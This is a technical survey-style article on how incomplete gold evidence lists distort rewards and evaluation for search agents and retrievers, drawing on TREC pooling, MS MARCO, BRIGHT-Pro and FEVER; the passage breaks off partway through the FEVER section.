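# Incomplete gold evidence in the training of search agents

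## Gold evidence lists and the rewards built on them

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries over several steps, reads the results and returns an answer or a set of documents. Earlier systems usually searched once, when a program fetched passages for the user's question and the model wrote its answer from them. In a search agent, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift across the field.

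Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring an answer requires a reference answer, and scoring the search that led to it often requires a gold evidence set, which consists of the documents or passages that a dataset lists as the correct support for the question.

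Gold evidence sets are rarely complete. An unlisted document that supports a fact just as well as a listed one is a valid alternative source. Scoring such a document as irrelevant is a false negative. How much harm this does depends on how the list was made and how the reward uses it.

### What happens in one rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a question during training. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that several later systems follow. The model first writes out its reasoning. If it lacks a piece of knowledge, it writes a query between two special markers. When the surrounding program detects the closing marker, it sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top results into the text. The model then continues from there. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The training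 update then applies only to the words the model wrote, not to the retrieved passages.

The search engine in these experiments often searches a fixed local collection. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, split into more than 29 million 100-word passages. The search engine returns three passages per query.

### Where gold evidence sets come from

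Some lists come from annotators. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe how crowdworkers built HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions that each require two Wikipedia lookups. The workers wrote each question from a chain of documents and marked the supporting paragraphs. Other teams start with the question and judge documents afterwards. *RIVO* (2026), a paper on agents for long research tasks, breaks each question into clues and labels a document positive if it sufficiently supports at least one of them. Among the positives, annotators mark as gold only those from which a reader could derive or verify the final answer. The usual definition of "gold" is broader and includes intermediate documents as well.

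A cheaper method is to pick a passage, write a question that it answers and record the passage as the evidence. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), which builds retrieval tests for specialised document collections, points out that other passages may also contain the answer, and a retriever that returns one of those loses credit for a correct result.

For literature search, where the right output is a set of papers, builders can use the references of a published paper as the gold list. This list can omit relevant papers, because an author who cites five papers for a claim has not necessarily judged a sixth irrelevant.

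Generating questions automatically removes most of the human work. Han and colleagues sample a chain of linked Wikipedia pages, have a small language model write a question by working backward along the chain, and keep the question only if the chain is necessary and sufficient to answer it. This produces 4,000 training questions. Huang and colleagues start with pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and are related in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They join these relations into 14,000 questions of up to four steps and store the passage that each step's relation came from.

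In each of these methods, the builder needs enough evidence to show that the question has an answer, and can stop after finding it. Showing that no other document could serve as evidence takes much more work, because the builder would have to search the whole collection for every fact.

### Outcome rewards and evidence-coverage rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and does not use the gold evidence set. Jin and colleagues use exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after simple normalisation and 0 otherwise.

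The reward reaches the model through a comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm for search agents, the model produces a group of rollouts for the same question. The group-relative advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the mean reward of the group, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

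$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. If one rollout in a group of four answers correctly and the others fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages (computed with the sample standard deviation) are 1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure.

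*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all rollouts in a group succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small. One success among eight rollouts receives an advantage of about 2.5, while each of four successes among eight receives about 0.9. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects, including differences that come only from a missing label.

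If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common early in training. *EviBack* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 512 groups of eight rollouts from the first steps of training a small model with an exact-match reward. Every rollout scored 0 in 353 groups and 1 in 21 groups, so rewards differed in only 138 groups (27%).

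An evidence-coverage reward fills part of this gap. It equals the share of the gold evidence set that the agent retrieved, so a rollout that found half the evidence but answered wrongly scores higher than one that found none. Han and colleagues compute this share over all documents retrieved during the rollout and give it the same weight as the outcome reward. Huang and colleagues count subquestions instead of documents, treating a subquestion as covered once the agent has retrieved all the passages attached to it. *Harness-1* (2026) trains agents to return a selected set of at most 30 documents. It measures coverage in that final set separately from coverage over everything the agent came across, and its combined score also includes precision, at a lower weight.

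Such rewards are worth using even though they depend on a list, because they have improved agents' answers. With few rollouts per question, Han and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter agent averaged 16.5% exact match over six benchmarks when trained on the outcome reward alone, and 20.0% with the coverage reward added. For Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, average F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) rose from 51.25 to 52.64 when the total reward included coverage, and to 54.34 when only the queries that had found the evidence received the credit.

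*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no consistent gain from a retrieval bonus, and average exact match for one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.434 to 0.419. Its bonus was different, though, because it applied only when the final answer was wrong and checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. This check needs no gold evidence set, but it overlooks intermediate facts and can credit a document that does not support the needed fact (a false positive).

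### True coverage and measured coverage

Suppose that a question needs the facts f₁ to fₙ. For each fact fᵢ, let Sᵢ be the set of all documents that support it, and let Gᵢ be the documents that the gold list gives for it, usually only one. Let R be the documents that the agent retrieved in a rollout. Then

$$\text{true coverage} = \frac{|\{i : R \cap S_i \neq \emptyset\}|}{n} \qquad \text{measured coverage} = \frac{|\{i : R \cap G_i \neq \emptyset\}|}{n}$$

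True coverage is the share of facts for which the agent retrieved any supporting document, and measured coverage is the share for which it retrieved a listed one. If every listed document supports its fact, Gᵢ is a subset of Sᵢ, so measured coverage cannot exceed true coverage. The difference is the share of facts that the agent found only in unlisted documents.

Shortened to two facts, one of Huang and colleagues' questions about the kings of Burma is "Who was the father of the king who reigned from 1171 to 1174?" The agent needs to know that the king was Naratheinkha (f₁) and that his father was Narathu (f₂). Suppose the gold list gives one Wikipedia passage for each fact, and four rollouts all answer "Narathu". The last column gives the reward when coverage and exact match have equal weight.

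| Rollout | Documents retrieved | True coverage | Measured coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both listed passages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | The listed passage for f₁; a university history page for f₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | A museum chronology for f₁; the university page for f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | The listed passage for f₁ only; the father's name is a guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The agent established both facts in rollouts B and C. Yet B scores no better than D, where the agent established one fact and guessed the other, and C scores lowest of all. An outcome reward would have given all four rollouts the same score, which is fair to B and C but also gives D full credit for a guess.

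The size of the gap depends on how often facts recur. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this recurrence for questions about long documents with charts and tables. They identified the facts each question requires and searched the document for every place that states the same value for the same entity. In their main test sample, 19.5% of questions had at least one such copy outside the gold evidence.

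On 46 questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, the keyword retriever BM25 ranked the gold evidence first 19.6% of the time. Its score rose to 43.5% when any equivalent page counted. The best retriever in the comparison, which reads images of the pages, rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. Incomplete lists understated both systems and exaggerated the difference between them. Over all 208 questions, counting equivalent pages raised the scores by only 3 to 5 points.

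A language model made these annotations. Two human reviewers checked 60 questions and found that the model had missed copies more often than it had reported copies that did not exist. Correcting for this would put the share of affected questions at 30% or slightly above, although that estimate is based on very few cases. The study concerns retrieval within a single document and did not involve training an agent.

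Cho and Lee's figures suggest that how often a fact recurs depends heavily on the kind of collection. They found that 63.2% of facts in company financial filings also appear in a different passage of the same collection, compared with 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for United States federal law and 1.4% for a Wikipedia sample. On those figures, an agent that searches only Wikipedia would seldom find an unlisted passage that states the same fact as a listed one. The Wikipedia sample held only 3,218 passages, though, and a fact has many more places to recur in the whole encyclopedia. An agent on the open web can also find the same fact on sites outside any one collection.

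### Four kinds of error in the evidence label

**Missing equivalents** are documents in the agent's own collection that support a fact but are not on the gold evidence list. The copies that Yuan and colleagues counted are examples.

**Corpus-bound labels** cover documents from only one collection. *SEEDS* (2026), which trains an agent to choose which search results to open, gives credit on HotpotQA questions for pages whose titles match the annotated Wikipedia titles. Other documents that contain the answer are neutral and earn nothing. If such a reward were used on the open web, a newspaper article or an official record could support the fact but still fail the title match.

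**Unreachable gold** is a document on the gold evidence list that is missing from the collection the agent searches, so the agent cannot earn credit for retrieving it. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a comparison of training methods for search agents, found that 3,321 of 9,000 training questions (37%) had gold evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

**Stale labels** were correct when written but no longer match the world or the page. For example, the holder of an office changes, or an editor removes the sentence that supported the answer. The listed document may then no longer support the fact, but the agent still earns credit for it, so measured coverage can exceed true coverage. Annotation mistakes have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues checked 220 questions in one benchmark and found wrong gold pages in 12, some because an annotator had confused the printed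 page number with the page's position in the file.

An error in the evidence label causes documents the agent found to be graded incorrectly, which can lower a rollout's reward even when its final answer is right. Outcome rewards that use no evidence list avoid this problem, but an error in the answer label still distorts them because the final answer is graded incorrectly.

Answer-label errors are common enough that dropping the evidence list does not avoid the problem. Ma and colleagues hand-labelled 240 of the 3,457 rollouts in their sample that had scored 0 on exact match, then weighted the results to represent all 3,457. They estimate that 16.7% were correct in meaning and failed only on wording, 18.9% retrieved sufficient evidence but gave a wrong, partial or unfinished answer, and 64.5% lacked sufficient or unambiguous evidence. The outcome reward was zero for all three groups.

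## MS MARCO and BRIGHT: counting the valid documents that annotators missed

Annotators can judge only the documents they see, so the method for choosing those documents largely determines which valid ones the finished list omits. Researchers who evaluate search engines were studying this problem decades before anyone trained a search agent, and they have measured how much annotators miss.

### Pooling

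The first test collections for search engines were small enough for people to judge every document against every question. Larger collections depend on pooling. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how the organisers run a variety of search systems on the same question and merge the top k documents from each into a pool. Assessors judge the documents in the pool, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant.

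TREC, a series of annual evaluation workshops that began in 1992, built its collections this way. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that an average TREC collection had 50 questions and about 800,000 documents. Assessors judged 1,000 to 2,000 documents per question, at most 0.25% of the collection.

*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) examined whether unjudged documents made TREC's results unfair. It found that the relative performance of the systems appeared reliable, but that measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a system finds, was too high. Many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool, and because they are missing from the total, a system that contributed to the pool seems to have found a larger share than it did. A system that did not contribute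 is underrated, because any relevant document that it alone finds counts as irrelevant.

Zobel measured the second effect by deleting, for each contributing system, the relevant documents that only that system had added to the pool, then rescoring the system. Buckley and colleagues report that scores changed by 0.5% on average in one TREC collection and 2.2% in another. Replacing the assessors can change scores by about as much, so the organisers treated the collections as fair to new systems. According to a summary by NIST, the United States standards institute that runs TREC, the missed documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across questions.

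If errors affect all systems about equally, a comparison averaged over 50 questions can still be reliable. They are a bigger problem for training a search agent, because each rollout is compared only with other rollouts for the same question. If the list of valid documents for that question is especially incomplete, the comparison can be wrong even if the errors cancel out over the whole dataset.

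Pooling can also underrate whole systems. In 2005, TREC participants pooled results from 50 runs over about a million news articles. One run built its queries from 250 terms that were frequent in relevant documents from an earlier collection. Of the 2,750 documents it placed in the pool, 405 were relevant and had not been contributed by any other run. Without those 405, its mean average precision (a measure of how near the top a system ranks the relevant documents) would have fallen by 23%, from 0.266 to 0.202.

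Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the questions. Most systems give their top ranks to documents that contain the words of the question's title. In a large collection, these documents are numerous enough to fill the pool, so relevant documents with different wording never reach the assessors. An agent that rewrites its query after each result could easily find those differently worded documents, so it may resemble the unusual run more than the other 49. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues describe pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*.

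### Leaving unjudged documents out of the score

Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure, bpref, that ignores unjudged documents instead of treating them as irrelevant. For a question with R known relevant documents,

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \left(1 - \frac{|\,n \text{ ranked higher than } r\,|}{R}\right)$$

where r is a relevant document and n is one of the first R documents in the ranking that assessors judged irrelevant. Suppose that R is 2 and a system returns an unjudged document, a relevant one, an irrelevant one and another relevant one, in that order. The first relevant document has no judged-irrelevant document above it and scores 1. The second has one above it and scores 0.5, so bpref is 0.75. Any number of extra unjudged documents would leave this score unchanged.

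To test the measure, they randomly deleted judgments from three TREC collections until 1% remained, checking at each step whether the systems still ranked in the same order. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, and treated rankings with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent. The usual measures failed to preserve the original order as judgments were removed. With a slightly modified version of bpref, τ stayed above 0.9 until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection and three quarters in another.

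Tests also covered the reverse fault, unreachable gold, in which a listed document no longer exists in the collection. Rankings changed little until about half of the documents were missing.

Both results depend on random deletion. Real gaps depend on which documents the systems that filled the pool tended to retrieve, and Buckley and Voorhees accept that bpref might be unfair to a good system that retrieves documents for new reasons. Bpref also requires documents that someone has judged irrelevant. Most gold evidence sets record only the correct documents, so a reward built on them cannot distinguish an irrelevant document from an unjudged one.

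### MS MARCO: about one labelled passage per question

MS MARCO is a widely used dataset of questions that people typed into the search engine Bing, with 8.8 million passages from web pages. According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021), Bing retrieved its top documents for each question, a program extracted ten candidate passages from them, and an assessor looked at the ten together and picked one that contained an answer. Some assessors picked two or more, but they didn't have to find every answer or the best one. In effect, assessors judged a pool of ten passages per question from a single system.

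Of the 6,980 questions in the MS MARCO development set, 94% have exactly one labelled passage and none has more than four. The dataset's creators acknowledged that other passages in the collection probably contain answers too.

DuReader-retrieval, a Chinese dataset, gives some idea of how much a wider pool would have added. For its training questions, annotators looked at the top five results from the search engine Baidu. For its development questions, the builders pooled results from more and stronger retrievers. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) reports an average of 2.57 labelled passages per training question and 4.93 per development question. If the two sets of questions are otherwise similar, the narrow pool missed nearly half of the passages that the wider one would have included.

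Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, checked MS MARCO itself for missing labels by hand. For 100 questions, they read the passages that their retriever ranked at the top but that had no label, and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. For a question about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, for example, the labelled passage describes the Thompson test, and the retriever's first result, which had no label, also names it. The sample is small, and "highly relevant" is a looser standard than containing the answer, so 70% is best read as a rough figure for the very top of the ranking.

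Arabzadeh and colleagues used a different test on all 6,980 development questions. They compared the labelled passage with the first result from a search system that was well over a year old and had fallen to 30th on the MS MARCO leaderboard. The two passages were the same for 1,868 questions (27%). For the other 5,112, crowdworkers saw both passages and chose the better answer. They preferred the system's passage 2,996 times and the labelled one 2,116 times.

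The leaderboard would have counted all 5,112 of those first results as errors. It ranks systems by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the labelled passage, so a system gets a perfect score only if it always puts the labelled passage first. Based on these preferences, users would choose the 30th-placed system's first result over a perfect scorer's more often than the reverse.

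For the 1,868 questions where the system had ranked the labelled passage first, workers compared it with the system's second choice and preferred the labelled passage 1,228 times to 640. They were therefore not simply biased against labelled passages. The experiment shows that labelled passages are often not the best available, but it does not give a false-negative rate, because workers only chose between two passages, which could both be valid or both be invalid.

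For about 500 questions, Arabzadeh and colleagues also pooled the first result from each available leading system, asked workers to choose the best, and rescored the systems. They concluded that MS MARCO's labels may no longer be adequate for detecting real improvements. They propose keeping the best known answer to each question and comparing it with any new passage that a system ranks first. This requires far fewer judgments than listing every valid passage, and it suits a search engine that needs one good result at the top. An agent collecting evidence for several facts would still need to know which other passages are valid.

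### What missing labels do to a retriever in training

A retriever learns from these lists in much the same way as a search agent does, and the damage is easier to isolate. Qu and colleagues trained a dual-encoder, a model that turns the question and each passage into vectors and scores a passage by how well the two match. For each question, training raises the score s⁺ of the labelled passage relative to the scores s₁ to s_m of passages that the procedure assumes are irrelevant (negatives). The loss is

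$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j}}$$

The derivative of L with respect to s_j is passage j's share of the denominator. Training therefore pushes a negative down harder the higher the model scores it, so the false negatives that the model judged most accurately receive the strongest corrections. If a valid but unlabelled passage scores the same as the labelled one and all other passages score far lower, its derivative is about 0.5, while that of an obviously irrelevant passage is close to zero.

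Random negatives seldom cause this problem, because a random passage from 8.8 million is almost always irrelevant. But they are too easy to teach the model much, so developers add hard negatives, which are high-ranking passages without a label. On MS MARCO, adding hard negatives lowered the MRR of Qu and colleagues' retriever from 33.32 to 26.03 (on a scale of 0 to 100, counting the top ten results).

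The team then trained a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and passage together. They kept a passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. With this filter, MRR rose to 36.38. Finally, they also used the cross-encoder to label passages for new questions, which brought MRR to 37.02.

The gain of more than ten points from filtering hard negatives probably overstates the effect of false negatives alone, because the filter also removes irrelevant passages that are difficult for the cross-encoder to classify. The MRR figures rely on development labels with the same gaps as the training labels, so they do not measure any improvement in finding unlabelled valid passages.

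*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) repeats the exercise with large language models as judges. It covers the BGE collection of training datasets. The largest of these, MS MARCO, has 485,823 questions with 25 hard negatives each. The first stage flagged at least one false negative for 391,965 MS MARCO questions, and the second stage reduced this to 326,301, or 67% of the total, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 56%. The lowest rate in any dataset was about 3%. Retrievers trained on the relabelled data did better on BEIR and AIR-Bench, two collections of retrieval tests.

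These rates are the share of questions with at least one false negative among 25 candidates, whereas the 70% in *RocketQA* is the share of top-ranked unlabelled passages that were relevant, so the two are not directly comparable. Across all datasets, 58% of the affected questions had only one false negative and 19% had two. If MS MARCO follows that distribution, the count of 326,301 implies that roughly 4% to 7% of its hard negatives were false.

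The difference is most likely due to rank, since valid passages become rarer further down the results. Search agents use the results near the top. Huang and colleagues' agent, for example, receives only three passages per query, and at those ranks the rate for MS MARCO is probably closer to 70% than to 5%.

The relabelling in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* excludes questions with more than seven false negatives, on the grounds that such questions, for example "what color is amber urine?", are likely to be ambiguous. Fewer than 1% of the questions with false negatives had eight or more, so the rule removes little data. A similar cut-off could be riskier for an agent's training questions, because it would also exclude clear questions whose answers appear on many pages.

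Incomplete gold evidence affects a search agent less directly than it affects a retriever. An evidence-coverage reward gives no credit for retrieving an unlisted document, but it does not explicitly push that document down. The rollout is at a disadvantage only if others in its group scored higher, either because they retrieved a listed document or for some other reason.

### BRIGHT-Pro: checking the old passages and finding new ones

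MS MARCO's questions are short, and one passage usually answers them. BRIGHT is a benchmark of harder questions, where a useful page may share few words with the question and a full answer may need several pages. For BRIGHT's questions from the Stack Exchange forums, annotators followed the links in accepted or highly rated answers and split the linked pages into gold passages. Each question's gold passages therefore come from pages that one or two forum users happened to cite.

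In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these lists as BRIGHT-Pro, which covers 739 questions in seven subjects. For each question, an expert in the field first divided the required reasoning into aspects, each a separate subproblem or point that a sound answer must address. The expert then rated each aspect's importance from 1 to 5, and the team scaled the ratings so that each question's weights add up to 1.

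The experts then re-examined the original gold passages, assigning each one to an aspect or discarding it if it gave no explicit and verifiable evidence. An initial screening had found that "a nontrivial portion" of these passages were only weakly connected to the question, so the original lists contained false positives as well as gaps. The experts also merged passages from the same page that supported the same aspect, so that a page would not earn credit several times just because it had been split.

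To fill the gaps, the experts searched the web for more evidence on each aspect, using ordinary search engines or AI tools such as Perplexity and ChatGPT. If a new page covered several aspects, they split it by aspect. The search sometimes revealed a missing or overlapping aspect, and they revised the scheme. A second expert from the same field checked every question. For a sample of 50, independent reviewers rated the importance of the aspects again. Their agreement with the original ratings was 0.742 on weighted Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

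The finished lists average 7.13 passages and 3.74 aspects per question. They still only sample the available evidence, omitting any page that appeared in neither the forum answer nor the experts' searches. Zhao and colleagues attribute the benchmark's limited size to the high cost of expert annotation.

### Credit by aspect

BRIGHT-Pro has two main measures for a list of results. Weighted aspect recall adds up the weights of all aspects for which the top k results contain at least one listed passage:

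$$\text{A-Recall@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C_j(k) \geq 1\}$$

Here w_j is the weight of aspect j, and C_j(k) is the number of listed passages for that aspect in the top k. If the weights are equal and facts replace aspects, this is the measured coverage defined earlier.

The other measure, α-nDCG, also accounts for order and repetition. The first listed passage for an aspect gets the aspect's full weight, and each later passage for the same aspect gets 1 − α times as much as the one before. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the value halves each time. The measure then divides the gain at rank r by log₂(r + 1), which gives more credit to early results, and divides the total by that of an ideal ordering.

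One of the Earth science questions asks how the Earth's inner core can be solid when its temperature, about 5,430 °C, is far above the normal melting point of an iron–nickel alloy. The experts gave it four aspects:

| Aspect | Weight | Listed passages |
|---|---|---|
| A. Melting points generally rise with pressure | 0.30 | 1 |
| B. The pressure in the inner core raises the melting point of iron above the local temperature | 0.30 | 2 |
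| C. Studies put the melting point of iron near the inner core's boundary at about 5,500–7,000 K | 0.20 | 2 |
| D. The melting curve crosses the Earth's temperature profile at that boundary | 0.20 | 2 |

Suppose three retrievers each return three valid passages. The third retriever finds a university lecture page that explains aspect A well but is not on the list.

| Results, in order | Share of listed passages found | Aspect recall | α-nDCG |
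|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, C | 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| B, A, C | 3/7 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B, A (unlisted lecture page), C | 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Aspect credit scores the second list above the first because it covers more of the answer, whereas a reward that counts documents would score them equally. The third list covers the same aspects as the second, yet it ties with the first on aspect recall and falls below it on α-nDCG. Under aspect credit, a missing label is harmless if the agent also finds a listed passage for the same aspect, but the agent loses the aspect's full weight if the unlisted passage is its only evidence for that aspect.

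### Which rankings changed

Zhao and colleagues scored 13 retrievers on BRIGHT-Pro and compared the results with the retrievers' scores on the original BRIGHT. The top five kept their order. The table shows the other eight, with each retriever's rank among all 13 in brackets.

| Retriever | BRIGHT, nDCG@10 | BRIGHT-Pro, α-nDCG@25 | BRIGHT-Pro, plain recall@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 23.7 (7) | 49.5 (6) | 55.4 (6) |
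| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 18.9 (10=) | 46.3 (7) | 53.4 (7) |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 17.9 (12) | 45.8 (8) | 51.0 (9) |
| GTE-7B | 22.5 (8) | 45.5 (9) | 51.9 (8) |
| GritLM | 21.0 (9) | 44.1 (10) | 49.8 (10) |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 (6) | 41.0 (11) | 47.9 (11) |
| BM25 | 14.5 (13) | 40.3 (12) | 45.8 (12) |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 18.9 (10=) | 39.4 (13) | 45.4 (13) |

ReasonIR-8B falls the furthest, from sixth to eleventh, even though its developers trained it for this kind of question. Zhao and colleagues blame its training data, which paired each question with a single correct passage and so trained it to find one good passage instead of a varied set.

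Plain recall, in the last column, ignores aspects and weights but gives almost the same order as α-nDCG. Most of the reordering therefore seems to come from the revised lists, with aspect credit adding little at this depth. The comparison with the original benchmark is less controlled, because the measure and the number of results changed along with the labels.

These differences shrank when an agent did the searching. On a sample of 175 questions, Zhao and colleagues gave each of ten retrievers to an agent running on GPT-5-mini, which could write a new query after reading each set of results. The keyword retriever BM25 has the lowest α-nDCG of these ten in the table above, where each retriever searches once with the original question. When the agent wrote the queries, BM25's α-nDCG was 51.5 after three rounds, close to the second-best retriever's 53.1.

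When the agent could decide when to stop searching, its average answer quality ranged only from 4.35 to 4.51 out of 5 across the ten retrievers. Weaker retrieval mostly led the agent to search more, from 5.1 searches with the best retriever to about 7.2 with the one that needed the most.

### Language models as relevance judges

Experts who re-examined the evidence produced lists for 739 questions, while language models checked hundreds of thousands. This difference in scale is the main argument for LLM relevance judges, language models that decide whether a document supports a fact or answers a question. *ARHN* (2026) extends relabelling to open-source models, which would let more developers use it.

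The accuracy of automatic checks depends on the model and the task. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-4o mini. The paper's second stage of checking cleared about 17% of the MS MARCO questions that the first had flagged, so a single pass would have produced noticeably different labels. Qu and colleagues checked their cross-encoder's confident decisions by hand and found more than 90% correct. That figure excludes the difficult passages, which scored between the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9. Yuan and colleagues' model erred mainly by missing valid copies.

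A judge can be accurate on average and still favour particular systems. If a judge and a retriever learned from similar data, they may both score the same irrelevant passages highly, so the judge will count the retriever's mistakes as correct. A judge may also score text higher if it resembles its own output. Buckley and Voorhees described a similar systematic error in 2004, warning that the methods then available for evaluating search without human judgments consistently rated good systems much too low.

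Such a bias could affect BRIGHT-Pro's test of agents, in which GPT-5 graded the answers of two agents, one running on GPT-5-mini and the other on Qwen3.5. The GPT-5-mini agent received higher average grades with all ten retrievers, by 0.37 to 0.62 points out of 5. It may have written better answers, but GPT-5 belongs to the same model family, so the grades alone cannot rule out bias.

One way to handle the bias is to compare only systems that it would affect equally. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare retrievers under the same agent. The same model therefore writes all the answers, and a preference for its style should affect each retriever about equally.

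Another approach is to give the judge less freedom. GPT-5 had to grade each answer against the experts' list of aspects and a reference answer, which GPT-5 had also written, using passages the experts chose. One of the researchers compared 40 of these reference answers blind with answers by the annotators and rated them almost equally (4.85 against 4.90 out of 5 for overall quality). This supports using the reference answers, but it does not test whether GPT-5 graded the agents' answers fairly.

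When an LLM judge shares a preference with one of the systems, that preference consistently favours the system, and adding more questions will not average it out. This remains a problem even though defenders of LLM judges can also point out that human assessors disagree and that replacing them changes scores too.

The effect of a judge's mistake also depends on how its decision is used. When Qu and colleagues' cross-encoder had low confidence about a passage, they left it out of the negatives and lost one training example among many. When a judge's decision is part of an agent's reward, a wrong "yes" gives credit for a document that does not support the fact, and training then makes the search that found it more likely. A developer who wants to use a judge to fill gaps in a gold evidence set therefore needs to know how often it accepts documents that do not support the fact, as well as how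 often it agrees with people overall.

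## FEVER and AVeriTeC: evidence from Wikipedia and evidence from the open web

An automated fact-checking system receives a claim, searches for evidence and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. Researchers who test such systems usually want to check both, so they need a gold evidence set for each claim. FEVER, a widely used dataset, takes all its evidence from Wikipedia. The later AVeriTeC takes its evidence from the open web, so the evidence a system returns can no longer be checked by matching it to a list of Wikipedia sentences.

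### How FEVER's annotators chose evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They also wrote altered versions, for example by negating a claim or replacing one person with another.

In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also selected the Wikipedia sentences that justified the verdict. They knew which page the claim came from but not which sentence. The interface showed them the introduction of that page and of the pages it linked to. They could add the introduction of any other Wikipedia page, but the guidelines advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

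An evidence set in FEVER is a minimal group of sentences that is enough to support or refute the claim. To support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank by population. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence. A claim can have several alternative evidence sets.

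The FEVER score gives a system one point for a claim if the verdict is right and the returned sentences include at least one complete set. If y is the correct verdict, ŷ the system's verdict, R the sentences it returned and E₁ to E_k the listed evidence sets, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } (y = \text{not enough info, or } E_j \subseteq R \text{ for some } j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

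A system that finds only one of the two sentences about the riots scores 0, while an evidence-coverage reward would give it half credit.

### How much evidence the annotators missed

To estimate how complete the evidence lists were, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence in the experts' lists, and 95.42% of the sentences they had selected were also in those lists. Omissions were therefore much more common than wrong selections.

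Many of the omissions came from claims with a lot of evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. Although such a claim is easy to verify, a system is especially likely to return an unlisted sentence for it.

FEVER's baseline system gave the right verdict for 50.91% of test claims, but its score fell to 31.87% when it also had to return listed evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of its errors. In 274 of them, the verdict was right but the system had not returned the listed evidence. In 210, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Some or all of those 210 may have had the wrong verdict, because a system can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If all 210 had the right verdict, crediting the new evidence would raise the baseline's score from about 32% to 47%.

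### Judging the evidence that systems submitted

Thorne and colleagues accepted that listing all the evidence was not feasible and recommended that people later judge the unlisted evidence that systems return. The organisers of the first FEVER competition did this with the submissions of 23 teams (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*).

At least one system had failed on 18,846 of the 19,998 test claims. The organisers sampled from these claims, favouring those that many systems had failed, and then sampled the submitted evidence, favouring the systems with higher scores. Volunteers from the teams and three organisers judged whether the sentences supported or refuted the claim. The paper gives an early count, made while the work was still under way:

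| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims examined | 618 |
| Annotations made | 1,003 |
| New evidence sets for supported or refuted claims | 308 |
| "Not enough info" claims that new evidence supported | 44 |
| "Not enough info" claims that new evidence refuted | 43 |
| Claims wrongly labelled as supported or refuted | 3 |

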